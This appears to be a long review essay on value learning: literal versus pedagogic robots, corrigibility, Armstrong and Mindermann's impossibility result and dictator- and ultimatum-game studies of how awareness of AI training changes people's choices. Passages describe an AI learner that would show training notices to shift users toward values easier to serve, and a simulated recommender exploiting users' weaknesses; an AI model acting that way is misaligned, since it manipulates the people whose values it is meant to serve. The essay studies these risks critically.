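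Milli and Dragan describe the literal robot as more robust, and in one sense the theorem supports this. The literal robot does no worse when people start to teach. Its lowest payoff is therefore with literal people, and the pedagogic robot does no better with them. But the theorem doesn't show that misreading a teacher lowers the payoff less than misreading a literal person does. In the grass example, each mistake lowers it by 0.5. A literal robot with a teacher ranks so high partly because teachers provide better data, and a developer choosing between robots can't also choose the people. If she knew that everyone was teaching exactly as the model assumes, she should still choose the pedagogic robot.

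### Why expecting lessons did not help

Real teachers may not follow the model, so Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people. Each robot had to guess which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct.

The pedagogic robot was least accurate with people who were just doing the task. As the theorem predicts, it did significantly worse with them than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot with people doing the task ranked third. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot, which was designed for people who are teaching, will be more accurate with them than the literal robot, but the literal robot was slightly more accurate. That difference was not significant, so the safest conclusion is that expecting to be taught brought no benefit even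 when people were teaching.

In simulations with teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one. The real teachers must therefore have departed from the model, and one reason seems to be that some of them barely taught. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent taught and the rest did not, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, but it was still more accurate than the literal robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. So people also departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and these reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

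Milli and Dragan tested whether a robot would guess rewards better if it allowed for people who teach only some of the time. In their model, each move is a lesson with some probability and an ordinary move otherwise. With that probability set at one half, the model predicted the teachers' moves far better than models in which people always or never teach, but a robot that used it was no better at guessing the rewards.

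Their explanation is that predicting behaviour and inferring values are different tasks. Suppose three people hold value A and six hold value B, and a third of each group takes a middle path. A model with these rates predicts behaviour well. But if the learner wrongly assumes that A and B are equally common, it will treat the middle path as neutral evidence, although two of the three people who took it hold B. A model that exaggerates how often B people take the middle path predicts behaviour less well but moves the learner towards the right answer, because its error happens to offset the learner's wrong assumption. A learner that predicts people's choices well may therefore still be wrong about what they want.

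In a later thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) concludes that the literal model is a robust choice even where people may be teaching. The evidence comes from one set of routes across coloured tiles and one model of teaching, so a better model of teaching might change the result.

### When nobody can correct a literal robot

Another kind of safety is whether a person can correct a robot that starts out wrong about her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a literal robot can lack this kind of safety even in a very simple task.

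A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order. A person who wants the first shape has to put her block at the side, while one who wants the second has no preference between the two positions. A literal robot therefore treats a block at the side as only twice as likely under the first shape as under the second.

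If the robot starts with a belief of 20 per cent in the first shape, the person can raise it to 33 per cent by putting her block at the side. The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and completes the same wrong shape. She cannot get the first shape whenever the robot's starting belief in it is below one third, however rational the robot thinks she is.

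A pedagogic robot infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have built upwards to make that clear, so it treats the block at the side as a signal for the first shape and adds another block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategy if every goal has its own signal, sending it carries no penalty, and the person chooses almost perfectly. They tested the method in simulation, not with people.

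They answer the worry about robustness by arguing that a pedagogic robot gives the person more control, whether or not its model of her is accurate. That is an advantage, but such a robot can also satisfy fewer people. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the first shape and the rest want the second. The literal robot always builds the second, so it satisfies 80 per cent. The pedagogic robot satisfies everybody if everybody teaches. If nobody teaches, half of those who want the second shape still start at the side and get the wrong result, so it satisfies only 60 per cent. The pedagogic robot does better than the literal one on average only if more than half of people teach.

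Reading people as teachers most helps those whose goals the robot assigns a low probability. A robot that interprets their choices literally fails all of them, and a developer may reasonably give those failures more weight than average performance.

### What a teacher has to know and want

People need to know what their values are to teach them. Ho and colleagues told their participants which tiles were safe, but nobody can tell a dictator what her β is. If she isn't sure whether it is 0.3 or 0.5, she can't pick the choice that conveys it best, and a learner that assumes she did will be too confident. Meaning Labs, in a short undated critique of the cooperative game, points out that someone may make coffee only to please her boss, and a robot watching her can't tell that she doesn't want the coffee herself. Her values may also change after the robot has learned them.

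A teacher must also want the AI to succeed, unlike the users who taught Microsoft's Tay to be racist. Less hostile people can also mislead an AI if it serves others whose wishes differ from theirs. Suppose an AI will use the average of two people's answers as its β. Ann wants it to use 0.3, and Bob answers 0.5. If Ann answers honestly, the AI uses 0.4. If she answers 0.1, it uses 0.3. She understands how the AI learns and acts on that, but an AI that took 0.1 as the value she wanted would be wrong. The cooperative game's assumption of a shared payoff is reasonable for a personal assistant but doubtful for a system that many people train.

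Finally, she has to guess how the AI learns, as did the responders in the experiments by Treiman and colleagues. A responder who rejected a $2 offer could have been trying to teach the AI any of several different lessons.

A person who rejects a $2 offer while training an AI may think that the AI will copy her standards. In that case, she is teaching it that $2 is too little for anyone, and she has a reason to reject only the offers she considers unfair. If she thinks it will try to please her instead, she might also reject $4 because she would like $5, much as a listener may skip a song she quite likes to get more of another kind.

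Or she may have been bargaining, because she expected the AI to keep as much money as it could. Suppose it will always offer the lowest amount she has accepted. She would rather have $2 than nothing, but by rejecting one offer each of $2, $3 and $4, she gives up $9 and raises every later offer from $2 to $5. She profits after three more rounds. A learner that treated her rejections as an honest lesson would infer that she finds anything below $5 unacceptable.

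When she is bargaining, she and the AI have opposed interests, so the cooperative game doesn't describe their interaction and Milli and Dragan's ranking doesn't apply. Another value learner that shares her goals might later study the same rejections to help her, but they would still be messages to the AI she was bargaining with. Interpreting them would require knowing what she believed about that AI.

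### Learners that take account of the teacher

People can be badly wrong about whether a machine is learning from them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some studies the robot did not learn at all, but its scripted movements, gaze and responses made people think it did. They changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. A product that merely seems responsive might have the same effect, so choices a developer treats as a baseline could already contain some teaching.

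Doing nothing can also be part of a lesson. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) identifies five strategies people use with robots, including stepping back so the robot can learn by itself and no longer intervening because it seems to have mastered the task. A learner that treats a lack of correction as approval will misunderstand people who are waiting for it to find its own mistake.

Some recent AI learners try to work out what their teacher has misunderstood. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue cards in the other. Teachers often keep showing cards that fit the rule and forget the ones that would exclude other rules. The agent tracked both what it had learned and what the teacher probably thought it had learned. When the two seemed to differ, it told the teacher. For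 example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to learn that shape mattered, but that the fill of the symbols might still matter too.

Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught this agent and two simpler ones. People chose more informative cards after this agent's feedback and rated that feedback as more useful. They did not finish significantly faster or feel more confident that it had understood, and many couldn't tell the agents apart. The task was simple, and everyone knew they were teaching. The agent had to infer what its teachers misunderstood, which is easier than inferring whether someone is teaching.

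A developer can also change what people do to suit the learner. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to make people's comparisons between stretches of behaviour match the assumptions of a learning algorithm. One method trained people to follow a particular model of preference. Another changed the question they had to answer, which had significant effects only for some models in some settings. The developer risks measuring her own instructions. Telling people which considerations should decide their answer goes well beyond telling them how the machine will use it.

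Explaining how the AI works carries less of that risk. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may turn out better if people find them easier to teach. In the ultimatum game, the developer could build an AI that copies people's standards and tell responders so in one sentence. A responder who believed the developer would have little reason to reject an offer she thought fair, so the AI could take her rejections more or less literally.

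## Whether behaviour alone can show which choices are distorted

A dictator might keep the 8 when she hasn't heard about training, but choose 6 each when she knows an AI is learning from her. A developer could correct the second choice, trust it or read it as a lesson. More data might seem able to settle which response is right, since one set of choices might stand out as the mistake if somebody watched her for long enough in enough situations.

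Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a learner can't tell from behaviour which choices are distorted unless it adds assumptions of its own. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and weakness of will. Nobody can observe either part, so the learner has to infer both from her behaviour.

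Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. A complete record of a woman's choices therefore fits the theory that she wants nothing and acts by rote, the theory that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, and the theory that she hates all of it and always picks the worst option. Watching her for longer can't help, because the theorem already assumes the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

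Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by using Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Every pair has to reproduce her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The absurd pairs add only a line or two to that program, so they are among the shortest.

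A sensible pair of wants and planner has to contain more, because it must specify where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would need a separate figure for the effect on each good. We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite, since reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

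Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible pairs are longer, but they do not prove it. The simplicity results also assume a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. Absurd pairs, such as one in which a person hates everything she does, needn't worry a developer much, since nobody will build an assistant based on them. The problem is serious when several believable pairs fit the same behaviour, as they do here.

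### Three accounts of the same two choices

In the utility function from the dictator game, the split of 8 and 2 (X) is worth 8 − 6β to her and the equal split (Y) is worth 6. Each account below assigns her a β and one other motive worth 1.8.

| Account | β | Further motive | Worth of X and Y, unaware | Worth of X and Y, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with an image motive | 0.2 | Y makes her look good when an AI is learning | 6.8 and 6 | 6.8 and 7.8 |
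| Fair, but tempted | 0.5 | The larger sum tempts her, unless she remembers that an AI is learning | 6.8 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
| Fair about rules, with an interest in teaching | 0.2 for her own money | Y teaches an AI to divide money equally between strangers | 6.8 and 6 | 6.8 and 7.8 |

On all three accounts, X leads by 0.8 when the dictator is unaware and Y leads by 1 when she is aware. Under the logit rule with σ = 1, she therefore picks Y 31 per cent of the time when unaware and 73 per cent when aware, whichever account is true, so even a thousand repetitions would not help the developer tell the accounts apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find a similar limit for people who are still learning to choose well. Without stronger assumptions about how these people learn, their behaviour reveals only the preferred action in each state. The dictator's choices likewise reveal only that she prefers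 X when unaware and Y when aware.

An AI would have to act differently depending on which account is right. Suppose it must decide for her, in private, whether she gets 10 and someone else gets nothing, or she gets 7 and the other person gets 5. If she is selfish with an image motive, it should take the 10, and it can't learn from her choices how to divide strangers' money. If she is fair but tempted, it should share, both here and when dividing strangers' money. If she is fair about rules, it should take the 10 for her but divide strangers' money equally.

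Even a developer who knew that the first account was true would have to decide how to model a person's wish to look good. The developer could put it in the reward function, as something the person wants, or in the planner, as something that distorts her choices. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so both models predict the same choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a very similar case in an appendix. They add a yes/no variable to the world that changes only how the person behaves. Their examples of what might flip it range from manipulative adverts to drug injections and coercive brain surgery. Three readings fit the person's behaviour. She may be rational throughout and value whatever she pursues after the flip. Her values may have stayed the same while the flip overrode them. Or the flip may have disabled her reasoning and, by coincidence, left her pursuing what she values in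 that state. After brain surgery, everybody would pick the second reading. With a training notice, it is much less clear which state is the altered one, and the mathematics works just as well with the labels swapped, so that something overrides her values in the baseline state instead.

Their model also gives a reason not to let the learner control whether people see a training notice. Suppose an AI can score 10 by serving the values a woman shows without a notice. With the notice, she shows different values that are easier to serve. The AI would score 100 by serving them if they were her real values, but only 5 if her original values were the real ones. If it gives the new values a 10 per cent chance of being real, its expected score with the notice is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5, or 14.5. That is more than 10, so it will show the notice even though, by its own estimate, the new values are probably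 not hers. Somebody else should therefore set the wording and timing of training notices before the learning starts.

### Training awareness as a frame

Economists have a method for judging what is good for people whose choices conflict, and it avoids guessing at what they want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, often called frames. These are features such as the default option or the time of day, which may affect what people choose but should not matter to whoever judges the result. They then replace revealed preference with a stricter relation, written P*:

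x P* y if she never chooses y in any welfare-relevant situation where x is available.

If training awareness is a frame, the dictator chose X in one frame and Y in the other, so neither option is better than the other by this standard. Anything a person picks in a frame that counts is a *weak welfare optimum*, meaning that no available option is unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* has no cycles and that it ranks more pairs of options than any other relation that never overrules a choice. So a developer who wants to respect all the dictator's choices has to leave this case undecided.

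The method still gives useful answers elsewhere. Suppose a longer series of choices, taken at face value, puts her β at 0.2 when she is unaware and 0.5 when she is aware. When she has 12 and can pay for someone with nothing to receive 6, she pays up to 1.5 at the lower β and up to 6 at the higher one. So an assistant can pay when the price is below 1.5 and refuse when it is above 6 without contradicting her in either frame. It has a reason to ask her only about prices in between. If awareness had raised her β only to 0.23, that range would run from 1.5 to about 1.8. Bernheim and Rangel prove in general that their criterion approaches the ordinary one as the inconsistencies shrink. A developer can more or less ignore the dispute where awareness barely changes people's choices, as seems to be the case in some settings.

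Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a researcher can learn about a population's preferences from the people who choose the same way in every frame. Suppose 30 per cent of an unaware group share equally and 50 per cent of an aware group do. If the notice never makes anyone less willing to share, then 30 per cent of people share either way, 50 per cent keep the larger sum either way, and 20 per cent switch. Among the consistent people, 37.5 per cent prefer to share. In the whole population the figure is between 30 and 50 per cent, and narrowing that range requires knowing how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the frame. People who switch are probably closer to indifferent between the two options than people who don't, so it may be wrong to assume that 37.5 per cent of them also prefer to share.

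Awareness may be more than a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would stay the same if somebody else made the decision for her. Anything that would, such as the colour of a car, belongs to the option, and anything that wouldn't, such as the moment at which she chooses, belongs to the frame. A training notice contains some of each. Its effects on strangers who will later face the AI belong to the option, so a split of 8 and 2 that also teaches the AI to be selfish is a different option from the same split alone. If those effects explain the switch, her choices never conflicted. A sense that someone is watching her choose belongs to the frame, because it disappears when the AI takes over the choosing. Most notices bring both at once, so comparing aware and unaware choices can't show how much of the switch comes from each.

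### Grounds for leaving one condition out

P* can decide the case only if the developer excludes one of the two conditions. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want a reason that doesn't rest on a hunch about what the person truly prefers. They are most confident about excluding choices in which someone misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which nobody would take as evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence of such a misunderstanding can come from outside the choices, such as from a simple test of what the person knew.

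This standard counts against several kinds of training data. A St. Louis responder who rejected $4 because she misunderstood how the AI learned was wrong about what her rejection would do, so her choice is suspect even though she knew she was training an AI. The choice of a user who ticked a consent box without reading about the training is also suspect, because she had the information and did not take it in. The case is harder when the developer hid the training from the user. She processed all the information she had, so strictly she passes the test. But if an AI was learning from her, her choice had consequences she did not know about, and it would be odd to treat that choice as the cleaner evidence of what she wants those consequences to be.

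The other grounds Bernheim and Rangel discuss are weaker. One could keep the choices that form a coherent pattern and drop isolated anomalies, but the dictator may be coherent within each condition. One could favour simple decisions, on the ground that people handle them better. That would favour the baseline choice, which doesn't require a guess about an algorithm. Favouring what she does most often would also favour the baseline, at least until AI systems are learning from nearly everything she does. Bernheim and Rangel object that frequency is hard to define, and that people may choose best in a rare condition.

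Showing her both choices and asking which one the AI should follow may not settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel argue that an answer to such a question is another choice made in a particular frame. Their example is someone who chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment. Any decision about which choice to honour also has to be made in advance, so it isn't neutral between the two. The same difficulty arises here, because she knows the AI is learning from her when she tells it which choice to follow. If concern for her image led her to split equally, it may also lead her to endorse the equal split.

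### Whether there is a preference to recover

Correcting a choice makes sense only if the person has an underlying preference that the choice failed to reflect. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have one. Preference purification means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, economists who do this imagine a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. These economists have not explained how that agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce an answer to every question.

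In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug put its median value at $7.12 when asked whether they would sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money put it at $3.12. This difference in presentation hardly seems a good reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, so something looks irrational. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A β of 0.2 in one condition and 0.5 in another raises the same difficulty.

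A perfect reasoner would not necessarily have a single valuation. Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also has complete information, unlimited powers of thought and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner may find that considerations of pleasure and health don't determine which is better. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following the same inclination as Joe and choosing the more prominent one. Likewise, a dictator with his powers could know everything about the recipient and still find that neither the case for keeping what the game gave her nor the case for equality is decisive. She could keep the 8 on an ordinary day and split it while teaching a machine, and neither choice would be an error.

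They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as a household paying more than it has to for the same electricity. Prices rank the tariffs independently of anybody's judgement, but nothing comparable ranks choices about generosity. Still, their argument shows only that purification may find no underlying preference. Some players in the dictator game surely do have a settled view about sharing, and temptation or an audience can push them away from it. A developer can't tell in advance which people have such a view.

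Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also hold that people construct their preferences, but from reasons and values that a learner could study. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The dictator might judge the split by what she earned, what is equal and what the other person would think. A training notice might add a fourth standard, the example she is setting, or change how she weighs the first three. On this model, the learner should try to record both the standards and the weighing, because a single β captures neither.

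She may also weigh X and Y and be unable to rank them, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding ten cents to X would be enough to make her choose it, but if she can't compare them, the ten cents makes no difference. A learner that averages her two choices treats her as indifferent, so it would treat the ten cents as enough to settle the choice.

An AI system can also help shape the preferences it learns. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if the only test is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, one that respects people looks the same as one that has shaped what they want. A notice inviting users to help make the AI generous might produce some of the generosity that the system then records.

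Defenders of purification say it never needed the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* bases the practice on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on a hidden process of reasoning. But always keeping the 8 and always sharing are both consistent, so consistency alone can't settle which to prefer. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the rival approaches differ mainly in the axiom they use to infer welfare from behaviour. One axiom holds that what is good for a person can't depend on context, which would mean that at most one of the dictator's choices is right, while the other gives authority to whatever she chooses, so that both choices count.

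### What further evidence can add

Developers don't have to rely on passive observation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that to an observer who only watches, a biased user in one environment can look identical to an unbiased user in a rescaled one, and proposes intervening to tell them apart. The three accounts of the dictator predict different responses to changes in her situation:

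| Change | Selfish, with an image motive | Fair, but tempted | Fair about rules, with an interest in teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI learns from her, but no person can ever see her choice | Keeps the 8 | Shares | Shares |
| Researchers watch her, but the AI discards her choice | Shares | Unclear | Keeps the 8 |
| No AI or audience, but she commits herself a day in advance | Keeps the 8 | Shares | Keeps the 8 |

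Such experiments would be worth running, but the theorem still applies to them. If she committed in advance to keeping the 8, a defender of the temptation account could answer that money tempts people a day ahead as well. If she shared when nobody could see, a defender of the image account could say that she wanted to impress herself. The results count against an account only if everyone has agreed beforehand how the motive in question behaves. They also can't determine whether a wish to look good should guide the assistant.

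Studying how she decides, as well as what she does, would help for the same limited purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps of her reasoning would show which motive she had. With people, though, a researcher has to interpret those steps, which requires assumptions about what brain states or verbal explanations mean.

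It also matters whether the choice is stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines the ratings used to train chatbots, separates genuine preferences from answers given without a preference, preferences formed on the spot, and artefacts of the measurement. It recommends repeating items across sessions to detect answers given without a preference, and rewording equivalent items to detect preferences formed on the spot. A developer could run the same tests with training notices. If a dictator shares under one wording and keeps the 8 under another, her aware choice is poor evidence of a lasting preference. A stable choice is weaker evidence that a preference is genuine, because a habit or a constant bias is stable too. This makes the persistence of the St. Louis rejections hard to interpret.

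The best evidence would combine these tests. Suppose a woman can explain what the AI will learn from her, has seen both of her choices, and gives the same verdict on them in different weeks and under different wordings, including when she knows that no AI will use her answer. That verdict seems a good basis for an assistant that acts for her, even if she formed it during the tests, because she considered it carefully and stands by it.

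That last step is a *normative assumption*, a premise about what ought to count that can't be derived from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can tell what others want because they share many such premises. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare these premises to the labelled examples a machine needs when it can't learn a category on its own. Some are so familiar that nobody states them, such as the premise that a red-faced person shouting insults is angry and that this is bad. Others rank a person's own preferences, such as by putting moral values above tastes. Because nobody could write out the full list, Gorman and Armstrong expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and revise them.

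Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more general assumption, that people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. A learner that assumes this can treat many apparent biases as sensible shortcuts and give more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this approach may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found, though Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of it and thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. The learner would favour the dictator's training-aware choice only if awareness makes her think for longer.

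Estimating a distortion in order to remove it also carries a risk, because an AI can use the estimate to exploit someone's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong simulated systems that recommend one of 1,000 videos each day. Each of 150 simulated users had five preferences and five irrational tendencies, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A system given both, and designed to get videos watched to the end, succeeded about 77 per cent of the time but left users worse off than if they had done something else (an average score of −2.4 against 0). A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy succeeded only about 46 per cent of the time but scored about +3. The simulation assumes that users gain nothing when a system panders to their weaknesses, so pandering was bound to score badly. Even so, a charity or a dishonest seller could exploit a measurement of how much someone will pay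 to look generous. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of working out people's biases first. For generosity, that would probably mean asking people, who would then know that the AI was using their answers to learn their values.

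## Whether people reflect more when they train an AI

A learner that gives more weight to careful choices should favour training-aware choices only if people think harder when making them. In their 2025 experiments on fast and slow thinking, Treiman and colleagues concluded that people who train an AI lean towards intuition. If that is right, a developer can't defend training-aware choices as more considered. But the researchers inferred this from what people chose, and people can make the same choice quickly or after long thought.

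### When accepting a low offer pays twice

In the earlier St. Louis experiments, a responder who expected to face the AI herself could reject a low offer as an investment. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, that participants realised it was worth giving up a little money now to "cash in" next time.

In three experiments in the 2025 study, participants again decided whether to accept splits of money, but those who trained an AI were now training a responder. It would answer proposals from them or from other participants in a follow-up session.

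Suppose a woman is offered $2 out of $10 and will later make ten proposals to the AI. If she accepts, she gets $2. If the AI then learns to accept such offers, she can keep $8 each time. If she rejects and the AI learns to reject anything below $4, she can keep only $6 each time. Rejecting therefore loses her $2 now and $20 over the ten later proposals, so anyone trying to earn as much as possible would accept.

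Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues took this as a sign of intuition, because they had designed the experiments to distinguish intuitive changes in behavior, driven by social norms, from deliberate ones, aimed at personal gain. They warn that people often build their biases into AI this way, which is a problem for systems meant to make optimal decisions.

The design rules out the investment explanation for people who would make the later proposals themselves, because teaching the AI to refuse low offers could only hurt them. It also gives the intuition account some support, because people rejected low offers both when this helped their future earnings and when it hurt them. They may not have worked out how the AI would use what it learned. However, someone who believes that nobody should accept $2 would also reject it in both designs.

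People may also have sacrificed less than it seems. If the woman in the example planned to offer $5 every time, an AI that rejects offers below $4 would not reduce her later earnings, so she gives up only the $2 by rejecting the offer. People who plan to make low offers would lose more, but people who dislike low offers are probably the least likely to plan on making them.

### Earning less and thinking less

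Participants may reject an offer after deliberating. One might spend a minute considering what an AI that accepts $1 would do, decide that it would reward greedy proposers, and reject the dollar for that reason, even though she earns less. Another might accept $2 in half a second because it is better than nothing. Inferring from a rejection that someone acted on intuition assumes that people deliberate to find the most profitable answer.

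Kool described rejections as calculation in comments to TRIADS, but he told WashU that participants in the 2024 experiments "could just be taking the easy way out".

How much we can infer from a rejection about whether someone deliberated depends on how deliberation affects rejection in general. If half of a group decide intuitively and half deliberate, and 60 per cent of the intuitive people reject an offer but only 40 per cent of the deliberators do, someone who rejects it has a 60 per cent chance of having decided intuitively. If those rates are the other way round, the chance is 40 per cent. If deliberation makes no difference to rejection, the chance stays at 50 per cent, so the rejection is no evidence either way.

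Some research supports the first version. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a scoping review, cites research linking intuitive thinking to rejecting offers and reflective thinking to accepting them, as well as a finding that people with higher cognitive ability accept lower offers. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) describes more mixed evidence. In several ultimatum-game studies, people rejected more offers when distracted or short of time, and fewer after a delay. Other studies failed to replicate those results, and a few found the opposite.

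Philippsen and colleagues also point out that a rejection reflects both a wish to punish and a willingness to cooperate. To separate the two, they used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player first chose whether to cooperate and could then pay to take money from the partner. They were most interested in players who cooperated and then punished a partner who hadn't.

In the first experiment, with 206 people, time pressure reduced this kind of punishment. In the second, pausing to deliberate increased it. In the third, some people were asked to think about self-interest before deciding and others to think about fairness, and those who thought about self-interest punished less.

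If the same is true of training, we need to know what a notice makes people think about as well as whether it makes them reflect. A notice that describes the AI as learning what people consider acceptable may lead them to think about fairness, while one that explains how the AI will answer their own proposals may lead them to think about money. Both groups could think equally hard and still teach the AI different things. Paying to punish a cheat is only roughly similar to turning down an offer, though, so this evidence weakens the intuition account but doesn't refute it.

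The consent-form experiments by Treiman and colleagues also make a pure reflex less likely. They saw a change only among people who read about the training, which suggests that the change required some attention and that not just any mention of AI training sets it off. Still, a person can read a notice and then react to the next offer without thinking.

### Time pressure and generosity

A larger body of research examines whether people are more generous when they decide quickly. Much of it uses the *public goods game*, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common project. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) examined a version with four players, in which every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each player, so a contributor lost 50 cents on each dollar while the group as a whole gained a dollar. Earlier experiments had found that people contributed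 more when they had to decide fast than when they were told to reflect.

The usual explanation is the *social heuristics hypothesis*. Cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, so they develop a habit of it and bring that habit into the laboratory. If they stop to think, they notice that cooperating doesn't benefit them there. By this account, deliberation makes people less generous, which is the opposite of what defenders of training-aware choices need.

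The evidence depends heavily on how researchers treat people who miss the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) report in *Is intuition really cooperative?* that many participants in the pivotal studies did not answer in time, and that the effect appeared only when the analysts left them out. Excluding latecomers can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a group of 100 contains 50 people who always contribute and 50 who never do, and a time limit changes nobody's choice. If 10 of the contributors and 30 of the others miss the deadline, 40 of the remaining 60 contribute, which raises the rate from 50 to 67 per cent. But including latecomers may hide a true effect, because they did not really decide under pressure.

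Improved tests by Isler and colleagues supported the hypothesis. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* found that time pressure increased cooperation even in a game presented as a contest that players could win only by not contributing. But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure and mental depletion favoured self-interested choices. It suggests that people have to recognise a new situation as similar to a familiar one before they can apply a cooperative habit to it, and that recognising the similarity takes a little effort.

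Both sets of results could be right if a little thought makes people more generous than none, and more thought makes them less generous again. It is too early to rely on that pattern. *Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* notes that support is still limited for the claim that other ways of inducing intuition make people cooperate more. With the evidence this unsettled, a developer can't tell from a generous or selfish choice whether the person thought about it.

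### Slow choices and hard choices

Longer decision times may be a sign of reflection, but people also slow down when they are torn between two options. Klockmann and colleagues' dictators took longer, and became less selfish, when they might later receive the recipient's share of the payments, and either could explain the delay. *Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* cites research in which conflict between options, rather than how intuitive a choice was, could explain the link between decision times and cooperation.

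The Frankfurt averages fit the explanation that people simply take longer when they are torn, though five averages can't prove it. Where the players' interests conflicted, dictators were slowest in the condition where they took the selfish option about half the time, and fastest in the one where they took it most often. The other three conditions fell between these two on both measures.

Taking longer doesn't make an answer more settled either. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, nearly everybody agreed on some pairs, while others divided people.

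| Repeated pairs | Average time per answer | How often people gave their own more common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everybody agreed | 7.5 to 7.8 seconds | 99.0 to 99.6% |
| People disagreed | 8.8 to 9.8 seconds | 85.8 to 87.9% |

Slower answers tended to be less stable, and to come from pairs that people found difficult. This compares hard questions with easy ones, so it doesn't show that thinking longer about the same question makes an answer worse. But a learner that used time as a measure of care would give extra weight to the answers people were most likely to change, including the hesitant judgements that Rawls would have set aside.

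### A habit or a settled view

The St. Louis rejections that persisted after the training ended might come from a habit, as Treiman and colleagues believe, or from a standard that people had thought through. Research on cooperation shows how a habit could form. *A dual-process approach to cooperative decision-making under uncertainty* describes evidence that people's first impulse changes with how their partners have behaved. They are quicker to defect after playing mostly with defectors, and lean further towards cooperation after playing with cooperators.

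*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* describes a more useful result, from an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand. Some people first played long repeated games, in which cooperating earned players more, while others played short ones, in which it didn't. This experience affected how they later treated anonymous strangers in one-off games, but only if they relied on heuristics rather than deliberation.

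That suggests a test of the St. Louis result. If participants later rejected low offers only out of habit, the rejections should come mainly from people who decide by rule of thumb and should fade when people have time to think. If participants had come to believe that low offers are unacceptable, the reflective ones should have kept rejecting them at least as often as the others.

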